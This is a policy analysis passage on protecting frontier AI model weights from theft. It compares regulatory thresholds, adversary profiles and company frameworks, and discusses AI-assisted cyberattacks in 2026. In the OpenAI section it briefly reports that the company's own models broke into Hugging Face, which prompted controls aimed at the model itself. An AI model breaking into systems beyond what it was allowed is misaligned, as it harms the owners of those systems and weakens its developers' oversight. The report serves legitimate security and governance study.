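| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Stop opportunistic theft by individuals and small teams |
| Replaces scarce experts in developing new ones | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Stop well-resourced teams, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| Automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Run ambitious security research projects and log all critical development work | Stop even top-tier states, probably with security near SL4, and insiders up to the chief executive |

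Anthropic has thus moved protection against states from its requirements to its recommendations. Earlier versions of its policy also committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when all competitors at its level have strong safeguards.

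Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on all developers, and that if the careful ones stop, the careless ones set the pace of development. This argument is only partly convincing for theft. If a thief can take an equally good model from a rival, better security at Anthropic achieves less. But when Anthropic has the strongest model, its security determines whether a thief can get that model, whatever its rivals do. The argument better explains why one company might not pause than why it should plan for weaker attackers.

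The SL4 recommendation for AI research has the same kind of mismatch as SAFE-AI. Its goal is for developers to prevent anyone backed by a top-tier state from doing significantly more harm with stolen weights, which is more than SL4 is designed to achieve. Anthropic adds that companies and countries bound by a credible safety regime don't need to treat each other as threats. The required security level would then depend on diplomacy as well as on the model.

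Anthropic also publishes security goals with dates. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built a prototype of its main research work under extreme security, though it had not given physical protection the same attention. Its broadest security goal, a long list of improvements against theft and tampering, is due by July 2027. The company thinks its models could plausibly automate AI research as early as the beginning of 2027, so they might reach the threshold before the defences are ready. Anthropic promises to maintain the rigour of its protections, but not any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

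### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels, High and Critical. A High model needs security controls during development and strong safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model needs safeguards against the associated risks during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, which makes sense because a model can be stolen before release. The levels apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For self-improvement, High triggers only security controls, according to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which also notes that the 2025 version did not yet specify the response to Critical.

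That omission began to matter in 2026. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company encrypted and further protected the weights, isolated its test environments, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the stricter requirements. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the company's first at this level. OpenAI acted before its tests were conclusive, as a rule about theft should require, but it had to decide on the measures when the model already existed.

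OpenAI was also responding to its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as reasons for better monitoring and containment throughout training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead and that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Some of the new controls therefore guard against the model itself as well as against thieves.

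SC Media reports that OpenAI has also said it will treat all future models as though they could reach High in cybersecurity. This removes the risk of discovering the capability too late, but it also means High no longer distinguishes one new model from another.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is the company's official framework under California's law and its public summary for the EU Code. It sorts cyber and weapons capabilities into three tiers. The security chapter lists encryption, approval by several people, staff screening, outside audits and attack exercises. It does not link any of these measures to a tier, so a reader cannot tell whether a model that finds new flaws in critical systems on its own gets better protection than one that explains known attacks. The chapter identifies only one kind of attacker, the insider. If OpenAI has named outside attackers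 in the version it gives to the AI Office, as the Code requires, the public cannot see it.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" and recommends a security level for each. It recommends roughly SL2 for a model that gives attackers with low to medium resources substantial help with mass-casualty weapons, roughly SL3 for a model that greatly accelerates AI research, and SL4 for one that can automate it. This is the clearest link between capability and attacker in the three policies, since each RAND level specifies an attacker's budget and team size. But the company presents the levels as recommendations for the whole field and says that its own adoption may depend on what others do.

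The three companies' security policies differ for models with similar biological capabilities. Anthropic plans for attacks by organised crime and terrorists. Google recommends only SL2, which is meant to stop a lone professional hacker, although Google's actual security may well be stronger. OpenAI promises security controls but does not publicly say which attackers they should stop. Because the capabilities are similar, the gap must come from differing judgements about who would try to steal such a model and how much a theft would add to the danger.

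### Who checks the companies?

At all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its defences are good enough. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's risk reports, which appear every three to six months. An outside body must review a report only if the trust that oversees the company asks for a review, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the defences would work.

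OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and a board committee oversees changes to the company's framework. Outside auditors test OpenAI's security controls against general standards such as ISO 27001. These audits can reveal careless practice, but they do not show which class of attacker the company could stop.

The table compares the instruments as they stood in December 2026.

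| Instrument and status | What puts a system in scope | Attacker named | Who names the attacker | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code; Act in force, Code voluntary | Presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP; Code exempts models weaker than public ones from its security commitment | Insiders, non-state outsiders and others the developer expects | The developer | The Commission's AI Office |
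| California's SB 53; in force | Above 10²⁶ FLOP; main duties above $500 million revenue | "Internal or external parties" | Nobody, unless the developer does | The attorney general, against the developer's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act; due January 2027 | Close to California's | No set class | Nobody, unless the developer does | A new state office and the attorney general |
| Defence act for fiscal 2026, section 1513; in force | AI bought by the Department of Defense, most capable first | Insiders and those who would steal or tamper, with no set strength | The department | The department, through contracts |
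| Export rule of January 2025; withdrawn | Closed weights above 10²⁶ FLOP | None; restricted destinations instead | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department, through licences |
| SAFE-AI; proposal by Mitch and colleagues | Tiers at 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP | Sophisticated states, for the top tier | The regulator | Government inspectors and testers |
| Anthropic, version 3.4; voluntary | Weapons and AI research capabilities | Most attackers under its own plan; states only in its industry recommendations | Anthropic | Company officers, with outside review in some cases |
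| OpenAI, two frameworks; company policy, one of them also filed under the laws above | High and Critical capabilities; legal compute thresholds for the governance framework | Insiders; no public class of outsider | OpenAI | Internal group, board committee and general security auditors |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0; voluntary | Critical capability levels | Those matching RAND's SL2 to SL4 | Google DeepMind, using RAND's scale | Mainly the company itself |

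## How well do profiles and thresholds keep up with change?

An adversary profile goes out of date when attackers gain abilities its drafters did not expect. A threshold goes out of date when developers can build an equally dangerous model with less computation, or when models become too capable for the tests that define it. Both happened within months in 2026, whereas regulators of older industries have often taken years to revise their rules.

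### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a post about AI-assisted attacks called *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The NCSC had seen a significant rise in these attacks since September, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which several AI agents look for weaknesses in systems exposed to the internet and try to exploit them. Some services went down, and intruders got into some systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* explains that these programs, the best known of which is ARTEX, began as legitimate tools for testing defences. Attackers often run them on open models or on commercial models accessed through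 illegal resellers.

The intruders used familiar methods, exploiting default or leaked passwords, misconfigured systems and similar weaknesses. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the NCSC believed that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. However, attackers could now work faster and more persistently at low cost.

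*Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. That is more than seven times the daily rate. But the regulator counts reports from companies, and one break-in at a cloud provider can lead to many reports. *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*, in The Straits Times, describes a case in which ransomware at one provider disabled services for 495 clients. Investigators also suspect that AI was involved in many of the breaches but have not established how many, so the figures are better evidence of a surge in attacks than of how much AI contributed to it.

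On 5 December, the FBI warned that hackers were using AI for several stages of an intrusion with limited human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that the hackers had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. In an earlier advisory, the FBI had found that ARTEX can cut the time from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to under three hours, according to Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı*.

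Very different groups use these tools. A Japanese academic told The Straits Times that the attackers in Japan seemed to want quick money and that there was no evidence of direct state involvement. American officials increasingly suspect that hackers affiliated with China used ARTEX against US government systems. US agencies have not confirmed this, and China denies it.

### Does a ranking by skill and staff still work?

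RAND's five classes of attacker are based on the assumption that skill, staff, time and money mostly rise together. Jackson and colleagues argue that the usual link between an attacker's sophistication and an attack's complexity no longer holds when AI can supply expertise instantly. Similarly, US agencies said in August, in comments on industrial controller attacks quoted by TechRadar, that AI-written scripts were "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop malicious tools. In *SoK*, a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) accept that sorting threats by type of actor helps set priorities, but object that it overlooks how AI changes what each type can do.

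An attacker's speed matters as well as their skill. A defence that looks adequate against one person working by hand may not be adequate against the same person with an automated tool. RAND's second class is one capable professional working for several weeks. If this person made ten independent attempts by hand, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. A tool that took three hours per attempt and ran continuously could make 224 attempts in four weeks, which would raise the chance to about 89%. The real increase would be smaller, because a tool that fails once will often fail again for the same reason.

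The number of people is therefore becoming a poor measure of an attacker's strength. Budget should remain a better measure, since money also buys computing power. Some differences between the classes are likely to last longer, because AI does not give a criminal group a state's legal cover or its access to other people's communications, and an armed break-in still requires people.

The NCSC's qualification also limits how much a profile needs to change. A developer that meets RAND's SL3 should not have default passwords on its systems. The autumn attacks are a good reason to enforce basic controls at every level, but a weaker reason to assume that every criminal can now do what a state can.

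A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, is more worrying for well-defended companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The model's cyber safeguards were off during the test, but a thief would also use stolen weights without safeguards. The NCSC's other caveats matter more. The network was not a perfect copy of a live one, and the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

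A regulator can keep a profile current by defining the attacker's tools as whatever is available at the time. For example, it could require a developer to withstand a small criminal group with the best AI model that anyone can download on the day of the test. The basic profile in the UK's Cyber Assessment Framework already works a little like this, because it covers common attacks that use widely available tools. ARTEX arguably falls within that profile without any change to the wording. However, the regulator still has to update the controls that go with the profile, and a company cannot know exactly what it will face when a new building opens in three years.

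### Why thresholds go out of date

AISI measures cyber capability by the length of task a model can complete on its own, measured in the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). A regulator planning to review a threshold after two years would have expected task length to increase eightfold under the first estimate and about 34-fold under the second. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded the faster trend. AISI did not know whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend.

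These two models also succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set, so the tasks could no longer measure progress properly. A law that defined dangerous models by their scores on these tasks would soon have treated models with very different capabilities the same way.

A proposal from May 2026 shows how quickly models can overtake a trigger. David Mussington, a former CISA official, wrote in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* that frontier models completed an average of 1.3 of the seven steps in realistic attacks on industrial control systems. He proposed that governments move from monitoring to active defence once models could complete four. In the same month, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all seven steps of its own industrial test in three of ten attempts.

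That result would clearly cross Mussington's line if the best attempt is what counts. If the average counts, the seven unsuccessful attempts would have had to average about 2.7 steps for the overall average to reach four. Mussington did not specify which count to use, and he wanted a standard public test that did not yet exist. A legislator would have to settle both points before a trigger like this could work.

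A compute threshold has a different problem, since better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Suppose the computation needed to train a model with a certain dangerous ability halves every year. If it takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, it would take only 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, well below the 10²⁶ FLOP line in California's law. Meanwhile, companies with more chips would train ordinary models above the line. No single threshold would then cover the dangerous models and exclude the ordinary ones.

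Developers and attackers can also make a model more capable without training it further. Mussington describes AgentFlow, an April 2026 project in which researchers put a mid-tier open model inside a "harness", software that directs several AI agents and checks their work. The system found ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser, two of them critical, and Google confirmed them all. The harness did not change the model's training compute. Mussington concludes that regulators should evaluate the model, the harness and the available computing power together. This makes sense for a capability test, but a result can then go out of date when somebody releases a better harness, even if the model does not change.

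Cheap open models also make a fixed threshold less useful. According to Mussington, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, performs about as well as frontier models on the coding tests most relevant to exploiting software flaws. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers are already adapting and retraining open models. Only models well ahead of the open ones still justify expensive protection against theft, and that group changes every few months. The results on Zero Energy suggest that even one generation's lead can matter a great deal, so protection is not pointless.

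### How long revisions have taken

The table shows what happened in three older regimes when their rules needed another look.

| Rule | Reason to reconsider | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear design basis threat | Attacks of September 2001 | New profile in April 2003; plants had 18 months to submit and carry out new plans | About three years |
| Electricity grid, low-impact systems | GAO's 2019 finding on coordinated attacks | FERC approved stronger controls in March 2026 | More than six years |
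| Chemical plants, cybersecurity guidance | Ordinary changes in technology and attacks | No review until after GAO criticised the delay | More than ten years |

The NRC's twice-yearly threat reviews seldom led to a new profile. The threat may rarely have changed enough to matter, so this does not prove neglect. But the NRC's experience shows that frequent reviews need not lead to frequent changes, which should reassure companies that worry about a new standard every year.

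The chemical programme's cybersecurity guidance, by contrast, was not a statute or a formal rule, so DHS could have revised it fairly easily. Yet GAO had to tell the department to review it, Defense Daily reported. The programme's performance standards were worded flexibly enough that a plant could in principle adopt newer defences at any time, but this did not help much because the official advice on how to meet the standards was still more than a decade old.

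The grid's delay came mostly from the number of steps. Almost three and a half years passed between NERC's review and FERC's approval of the resulting standard. AISI estimates that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it would double more than eight times in that period. AI rules that went through the same steps would be badly out of date before they took effect.

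### Who can update the AI laws

The EU made its compute threshold easier to change than the rest of the AI Act. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the 10²⁵ FLOP figure to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, has three months to object and can extend that by another three. The Commission can act faster on a single small model that turns out to be dangerous by designating it individually.

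California's legislature kept more control. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but only the legislature can change them. The SAFE-AI board that Mitch and colleagues propose could act faster than a legislature.

These powers mostly concern which models a law covers. Under the EU Code and California's law, developers decide which attackers to plan for, so they can revise their profiles without waiting for anyone. They can strengthen a profile or weaken it, and Anthropic weakened its own when it excluded more insiders. California requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, but this duty is of limited use if nobody outside the company can reject the result.

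### Balancing speed against stable rules

**Scheduled reviews** suit changes that a regulator can see coming. The NCSC had forecast that AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known weaknesses by 2027, which is roughly what happened. The pace was harder to predict, since AISI nearly halved its estimated doubling time within three months. A regulator could schedule a review every year and require another when a test result crosses a set level. It should have to publish a decision each time, even if it decides to change nothing. Letting the whole rule expire unless renewed would be riskier, because the chemical programme ended that way.

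**Emergency orders** are quicker, but they give companies and the public little say. The NRC's 2003 order led to a lawsuit, and the formal rule took four more years. Mitch and colleagues found that consultation and transparency make companies more likely to comply. A reasonable compromise would let an order take effect at once but expire after a year unless the regulator confirms it following public comment. This would work better for urgent changes to monitoring or access than for orders to build something.

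**Thresholds that follow the frontier** reduce the need for new decisions. A law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest known run. If that run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. If a rival then used 2 × 10²⁷, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10²⁶, and a model trained with 10²⁶ would no longer be covered, even though it could help somebody build a weapon just as well as before. A developer might also not know how much computation its rivals had used. A moving threshold is useful for choosing which new models to test first, but a regulator should keep protecting an older model until it has checked what that model can do or an equally capable one is freely available.

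**Delegating tests to a technical body** can make them much easier to update. AISI used one network for its test of Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had built a series of harder ones by December. A legislature could define the dangerous ability in words and let such a body choose the tests and pass marks. But technical bodies do not always act quickly. NERC, for example, saw no immediate need to act on GAO's finding. A body that sets AI thresholds would need deadlines and more independence from developers than NERC has from the utilities.

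Even with these remedies, secure facilities would still take years to build. If a regulator assumed a stronger attacker every year, a developer might delay construction until it knew the next version of the rule, or have to rebuild what it had just finished. The regulator could reduce this risk by revising some parts of a rule more often than others. Requirements for buildings and chips could assume a stronger attacker than today's and stay fixed for several years, while those for monitoring, passwords and software updates could change every year. For example, after AISI's December test, the NCSC advised organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, which requires staff and tools but no new buildings. The SL5 Task Force has started to divide the work this way by first drafting the requirements that take longest to prepare.

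## Which approach suits which aim, and what does each cost?

An AI system can need protection because it would be dangerous if stolen, or because people depend on it and would suffer if it failed. A rule designed to cover dangerous systems will often leave out essential ones, and vice versa. The right method therefore depends on what the drafter most wants to prevent and which mistakes the public can tolerate.

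### Three systems under four rules

Consider three invented systems:

- **Model A** is a frontier model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and its developer sells access to it as a general assistant.
- **Model B** took only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because its developer distilled it from a larger model. It kept much of the larger model's skill at cyberattacks, but the company that owns it uses it to review its own code.
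- **Model C** took 10²² FLOP. It assigns beds and staff across a network of twelve hospitals. A thief would have little use for it, but an outage or tampering could delay urgent care.

Model B is a realistic case. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports concern among American officials and developers that distillation is helping China and Russia build models with similar capabilities using much less money and computation. Some foreign developers buy logs of other people's conversations with a model, so they may never appear among its owner's customers.

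The table applies four possible rules to these systems.

| Rule | Systems covered | Attacker specified | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile alone: every developer must withstand ten experienced professionals with $1 million | A, B and C | A criminal syndicate | State services that want A |
| Compute line: models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | A | None | B and C |
| Capability line: models that can break into a defended company network on their own | A and B, if somebody tests B | None | C |
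| Impact of use: systems whose failure in their present job could cost lives | C | None | Theft of A or B for use elsewhere |

Lowering the compute line to the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP would still exclude B, which was trained with half that much compute. A line at 10²⁴ would include B, but also many ordinary models. The profile is the only one of the four rules that covers everything, but it requires the hospitals to pay for defences against theft that they hardly need, and it does not protect A from the attackers most likely to want it.

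A drafter should choose the capability line if the main fear is theft, with a compute estimate as an early warning, and the impact test if the main fear is disrupted services. Covering all three systems requires both tests, because A and B would need protection against theft, and C against tampering and outages. The drafter could then specify a state service as the attacker for A and a syndicate for B, since a state that can build its own hacking model has less reason to steal one.

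### What a wrong classification costs

The risk formula can be used to estimate the cost of each kind of mistake in dollars. The figures here are invented and cover only theft. Suppose strong defences cost a developer $20 million a year and cut a thief's chance of success from 50% to 10%.

Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that somebody tries to steal model B, and that a theft would do $2 billion of damage. The expected damage is 0.3 × 0.5 × $2 billion = $300 million a year without the defences and 0.3 × 0.1 × $2 billion = $60 million with them. A rule that wrongly leaves B out saves $20 million in security costs but adds $240 million in expected damage, a net cost of $220 million a year.

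For model C, suppose the chance of an attempt is 5% and a theft would do $5 million of damage. The same defences would reduce the expected damage by 0.05 × 0.4 × $5 million = $100,000. Including C therefore wastes $19.9 million a year.

In this example, one wrongful exclusion is about as bad as eleven needless inclusions. If a regulator cannot tell which models in a group are like B and which are like C, covering the whole group is worthwhile when more than about one in twelve (8%) are like B.

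This argument for covering the whole group depends on how likely an attempt on B is. If the chance were 3% instead of 30%, the defences would prevent only $24 million of expected damage, $4 million more than they cost. Covering the group would then make sense only if at least 83% of the models were like B. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about the rule's scope just because they estimate this chance differently.

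Cheaper protection makes the decision easier. Suppose basic controls cost $1 million and cut an attempt's chance of success from 50% to 30%. With the chance of an attempt still at 30%, they would be worthwhile even if only 1% of the models were like B. This favours basic controls for many systems and expensive controls for those that tests show to be dangerous.

The formula also doesn't account for who bears the costs and harms. A cost of $20 million is minor for the developer of A but might put a small company out of business, which would deprive its customers of a useful product. The people harmed by a theft, meanwhile, have no say in how well the developer protects its model.

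### How the methods compare

| Criterion | Adversary profile | Compute line | Capability line | Impact category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal certainty | Good if the profile gives numbers, poor if it says "sophisticated" | High, even before training | Low until testing ends | High for fixed criteria, lower for judged harm |
| Room for gaming | Choosing a weak attacker or an easy test | Moving work out of the main training run | Testing with poor tools | Splitting systems or understating harm |
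| Need for secrecy | High | Low | Some, to keep test answers out of training data | Low, but a published line shows attackers what is below it |
| Ease of audit | Hard, especially for state attackers | Easy | Needs expert testers | Easy for fixed criteria |
| Burden on small firms | Heavy unless another test limits the scope | Usually light | Testing costs, even for harmless models | Heavy for a small firm that runs an essential service |
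| Dangerous system most likely to be missed | One that attracts a stronger attacker | A small distilled model | One with an ability nobody tested | A powerful model in routine use |

The need for secrecy is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear power. A nuclear plant has people who are cleared to read the details of the attacker it must defend against. Mitch and colleagues point out that Google already handles classified data, but newer AI companies may lack the facilities to do so. A regulator could publish a general profile of the attacker and give the details only to cleared testers, but then a small developer would have to prepare without knowing exactly what it would be tested against.

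Regulators can sometimes address the risks a threshold misses by adding controls below it instead of moving it. GAO now counts its 2019 recommendation on coordinated attacks against the grid as implemented because FERC added controls for the systems below the threshold. The same approach could work for AI models just below a compute or capability threshold.

A rule can also require basic security functions without specifying an attacker. In 2023, IAPS recommended that developers start with this approach, because it had the most detailed guidance available, and then add measures against particular threats. IAPS thought broad measures such as good governance and insider security would also help against unknown threats, but warned that it can be hard to tell which of these measures matter most.

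### What RAND learned from older industries

The best source of evidence on how such rules work in practice is the 2025 comparison by Mitch and colleagues at RAND. They say they studied seven American regimes, but their overview lists eight: the rules for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, defence contractors' data, federal cloud services, health records and payment cards. They also read the relevant literature and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part during the change of administration.

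The researchers distinguished prescriptive standards, which specify the measures a firm must take, from flexible ones, which specify a result or let the firm respond to its own risks. Prescriptive standards are easier to understand and enforce. A security manager told the researchers that the rules for classified work were easier to follow because they were unambiguous. But prescriptive standards can be unsuitable for some sites. For example, requiring a fence makes little sense for a university building that stores dangerous chemicals in the middle of an open campus, where controlling access to the building would work better. Firms may also complete the required measures and assume that they are secure.

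Flexible standards let a firm choose the cheapest measures that work and adopt new ones as threats change. They also give the firm more opportunity to spend too little. Mitch and colleagues therefore consider it critical for the regulator to review each firm's security plan. These reviews take time and expertise and depend on the reviewer's judgement. The payment card industry uses a compromise, in which firms follow detailed rules unless they can show that an alternative achieves the same objective.

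An adversary profile is usually a flexible standard, because it specifies which attackers the developer must stop and lets the developer decide how. This should suit the largest AI developers, which have their own security teams and are few enough for a regulator to know well. A short list of required controls is probably better for smaller developers.

The evidence on small firms supports this. Small health care providers struggled to complete the risk assessments required by HIPAA, the health records law, because they lacked expertise and found the rules complex. Small defence contractors had to keep paying for system upgrades, assessments and training after the initial expense, and some gave up defence work. The federal government has responded with free counselling and training. These examples show that the rules burdened small firms, but not whether lighter rules would have protected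 the data as well.

The findings on self-certification are clearer. In the early years of HIPAA, the health department relied mainly on organisations' own assessments. When it began to audit a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. The Department of Defense also let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, but audits in 2019 found that some did not require a second proof of identity at login. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to remain eligible for contracts.

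Outside checks can fail too. Some scanning tools used by payment card assessors missed known flaws, so firms with serious weaknesses received certificates. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, but at one point the health department had only 60 investigators. Some federal agencies used cloud services without approval because the approval process was delayed. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to inspect, though each would be harder to assess.

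The researchers "were unable to draw firm conclusions" about which regimes work best because there was too little public data on how secure the regulated firms actually were. They could see whether firms followed the rules, but not whether attacks became less likely to succeed. They therefore based their ratings of a mandatory AI regime as "high" on security, and of voluntary co-operation as "low", on reasoned judgement rather than measurement.

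Their proposal for AI developers that sell to federal agencies shows the trade-off between strict rules and wide coverage. It combines impact with RAND's Security Levels. Models that handle personnel data would need protection between SL1 and SL3, those that handle law enforcement data SL4, and those that handle secret intelligence SL5. If the assessments from December 2026 are right, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would qualify for the upper two tiers. Developers could decline to take part, so the government would have to relax the requirements, pay for better security or do without the best models for its most sensitive work.

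### Attackers that no company can stop alone

The same problem would arise under a mandatory rule that required the developer of model A to withstand a leading state's intelligence service. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state-backed hackers. The company added that no leading developer had reached the required level.

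#### Should the duty stop where private means end?

A drafter could limit the profile to attackers that a company can reasonably be expected to stop, as the NRC does for private guards. Anthropic's plan follows a similar principle. The main argument for this limit is that if no company can meet a duty, the regulator must either ignore violations or punish every company.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, disagrees about how much companies can do. She told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to The Free Press Journal. Companies can also expand their capabilities. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. A former intelligence officer can bring experience of how spies work, but not continued access to secret files or a state's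 legal powers. A limit based on what companies do now would reward them for having spent too little on security.

The comparison with nuclear guards is also weak because guards at a plant can delay intruders until police or soldiers arrive. Someone who copies a model's weights may go unnoticed, and no outside force is waiting to recover them. If the developer only has to defend against attackers up to the level of organised crime, and the government has no specific duty to defend against stronger ones, nobody is responsible for stopping a state from stealing the weights.

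#### Should the state supply the rest?

Nevo argues that it should, because companies bear only part of the harm. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, for example, the developer's profits would not fall in peacetime. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, calls for stronger public-private partnerships and channels for sharing information.

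The table combines proposals from Nevo and from Mitch and colleagues, with the main difficulty of each.

| Form of help | What the government would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Tell developers which states are targeting which models, and how | Companies complain that official warnings are often irrelevant or hard to act on |
| Vetting | Grant clearances, investigate staff or check names against security databases | Clearances require US citizenship, and investigators have a backlog |
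| Testing | Attack developers' systems every quarter, with secret software flaws and physical break-ins | Government testers are scarce, and companies may not want them inside their networks |
| Protected sites | Own highly secure data centres and run them with companies | The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars |

Intelligence seems the easiest to provide, but more is not always better. One industry expert told the RAND researchers that the government shares too many technical details that companies can find for themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. A security team that receives more warnings than it can read may miss an important one.

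Vetting is harder because AI companies rely heavily on foreign-born researchers. A background check without a formal clearance could include them, but the government would need new legal powers to run it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the government could help with personnel security through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legislation.

Government testers could run tests that companies cannot easily buy, because some can use classified intelligence to imitate a particular state and they can take longer. CISA's testers once spent about eight months on a federal agency's network, while commercial tests typically last two to three months. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which the company's defenders watch the attack and adjust their defences as it happens. This would build trust, but it would be a weaker test than an attack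 without warning.

Protected sites have become more plausible since RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites for running trained models at SL5 and argues that they could be built now with proven technology, including links that carry data in only one direction. Nevo had earlier proposed small pilot sites that could also take in a model whose importance became clear only after training. Model A could move to such a site once trained, but it would still need protection during training.

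One objection to this approach is that taxpayers would be protecting a private company's most valuable property. A company that expected this help might also spend less of its own money on security, and a government that owned the building would gain influence over the model inside it. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says that government involvement is likely to be necessary but carries its own risks. A reasonable bargain would be to charge developers for the service and help only those that meet every part of the profile they can meet alone.

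#### Should a developer that cannot meet the profile wait?

The strictest rule is that nobody should build a model they cannot protect. Anthropic's earlier promise to pause came close to this, and so does Mitch and colleagues' proposal, which would let a regulator halt training. The Frontier Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer. None of these is a general ban on models that a state could steal.

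Timing is the best argument for waiting to train a model until its defences are built. War on the Rocks (2025), a national security publication, pointed out that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve within months. If a developer trains first and builds the defences later, the model is most exposed when it is newest and most valuable.

The usual reply is that China would not wait. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China". The article's own estimate is about six months.

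But the United States could also lose its lead through theft. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the lead is six months and theft would eliminate it. If a developer goes ahead without strong defences and the chance of theft is 60%, the expected loss is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 months. If it waits three months to finish the defences and the chance falls to 10%, it loses those three months plus an expected 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 months, for a total of 3.3 months. Waiting is slightly better. If the original chance of theft were 40%, the expected loss from going ahead would be only 2.4 months, and waiting would be worse.

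The example probably overstates what a thief would gain. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, so a Chinese developer with a stolen model could not use it on the same scale. But the calculation includes only the national lead and leaves out any harm from criminals or terrorists who obtained a copy.

The length of the wait matters most. RAND designed its SL3 controls for developers to introduce within six to 12 months, so a well-prepared company could largely avoid a delay if SL3 were required before training. The forum post estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Requiring SL5 before anyone trained a model like A could therefore amount to a ban of several years, and a legislator who wants that should say so openly.

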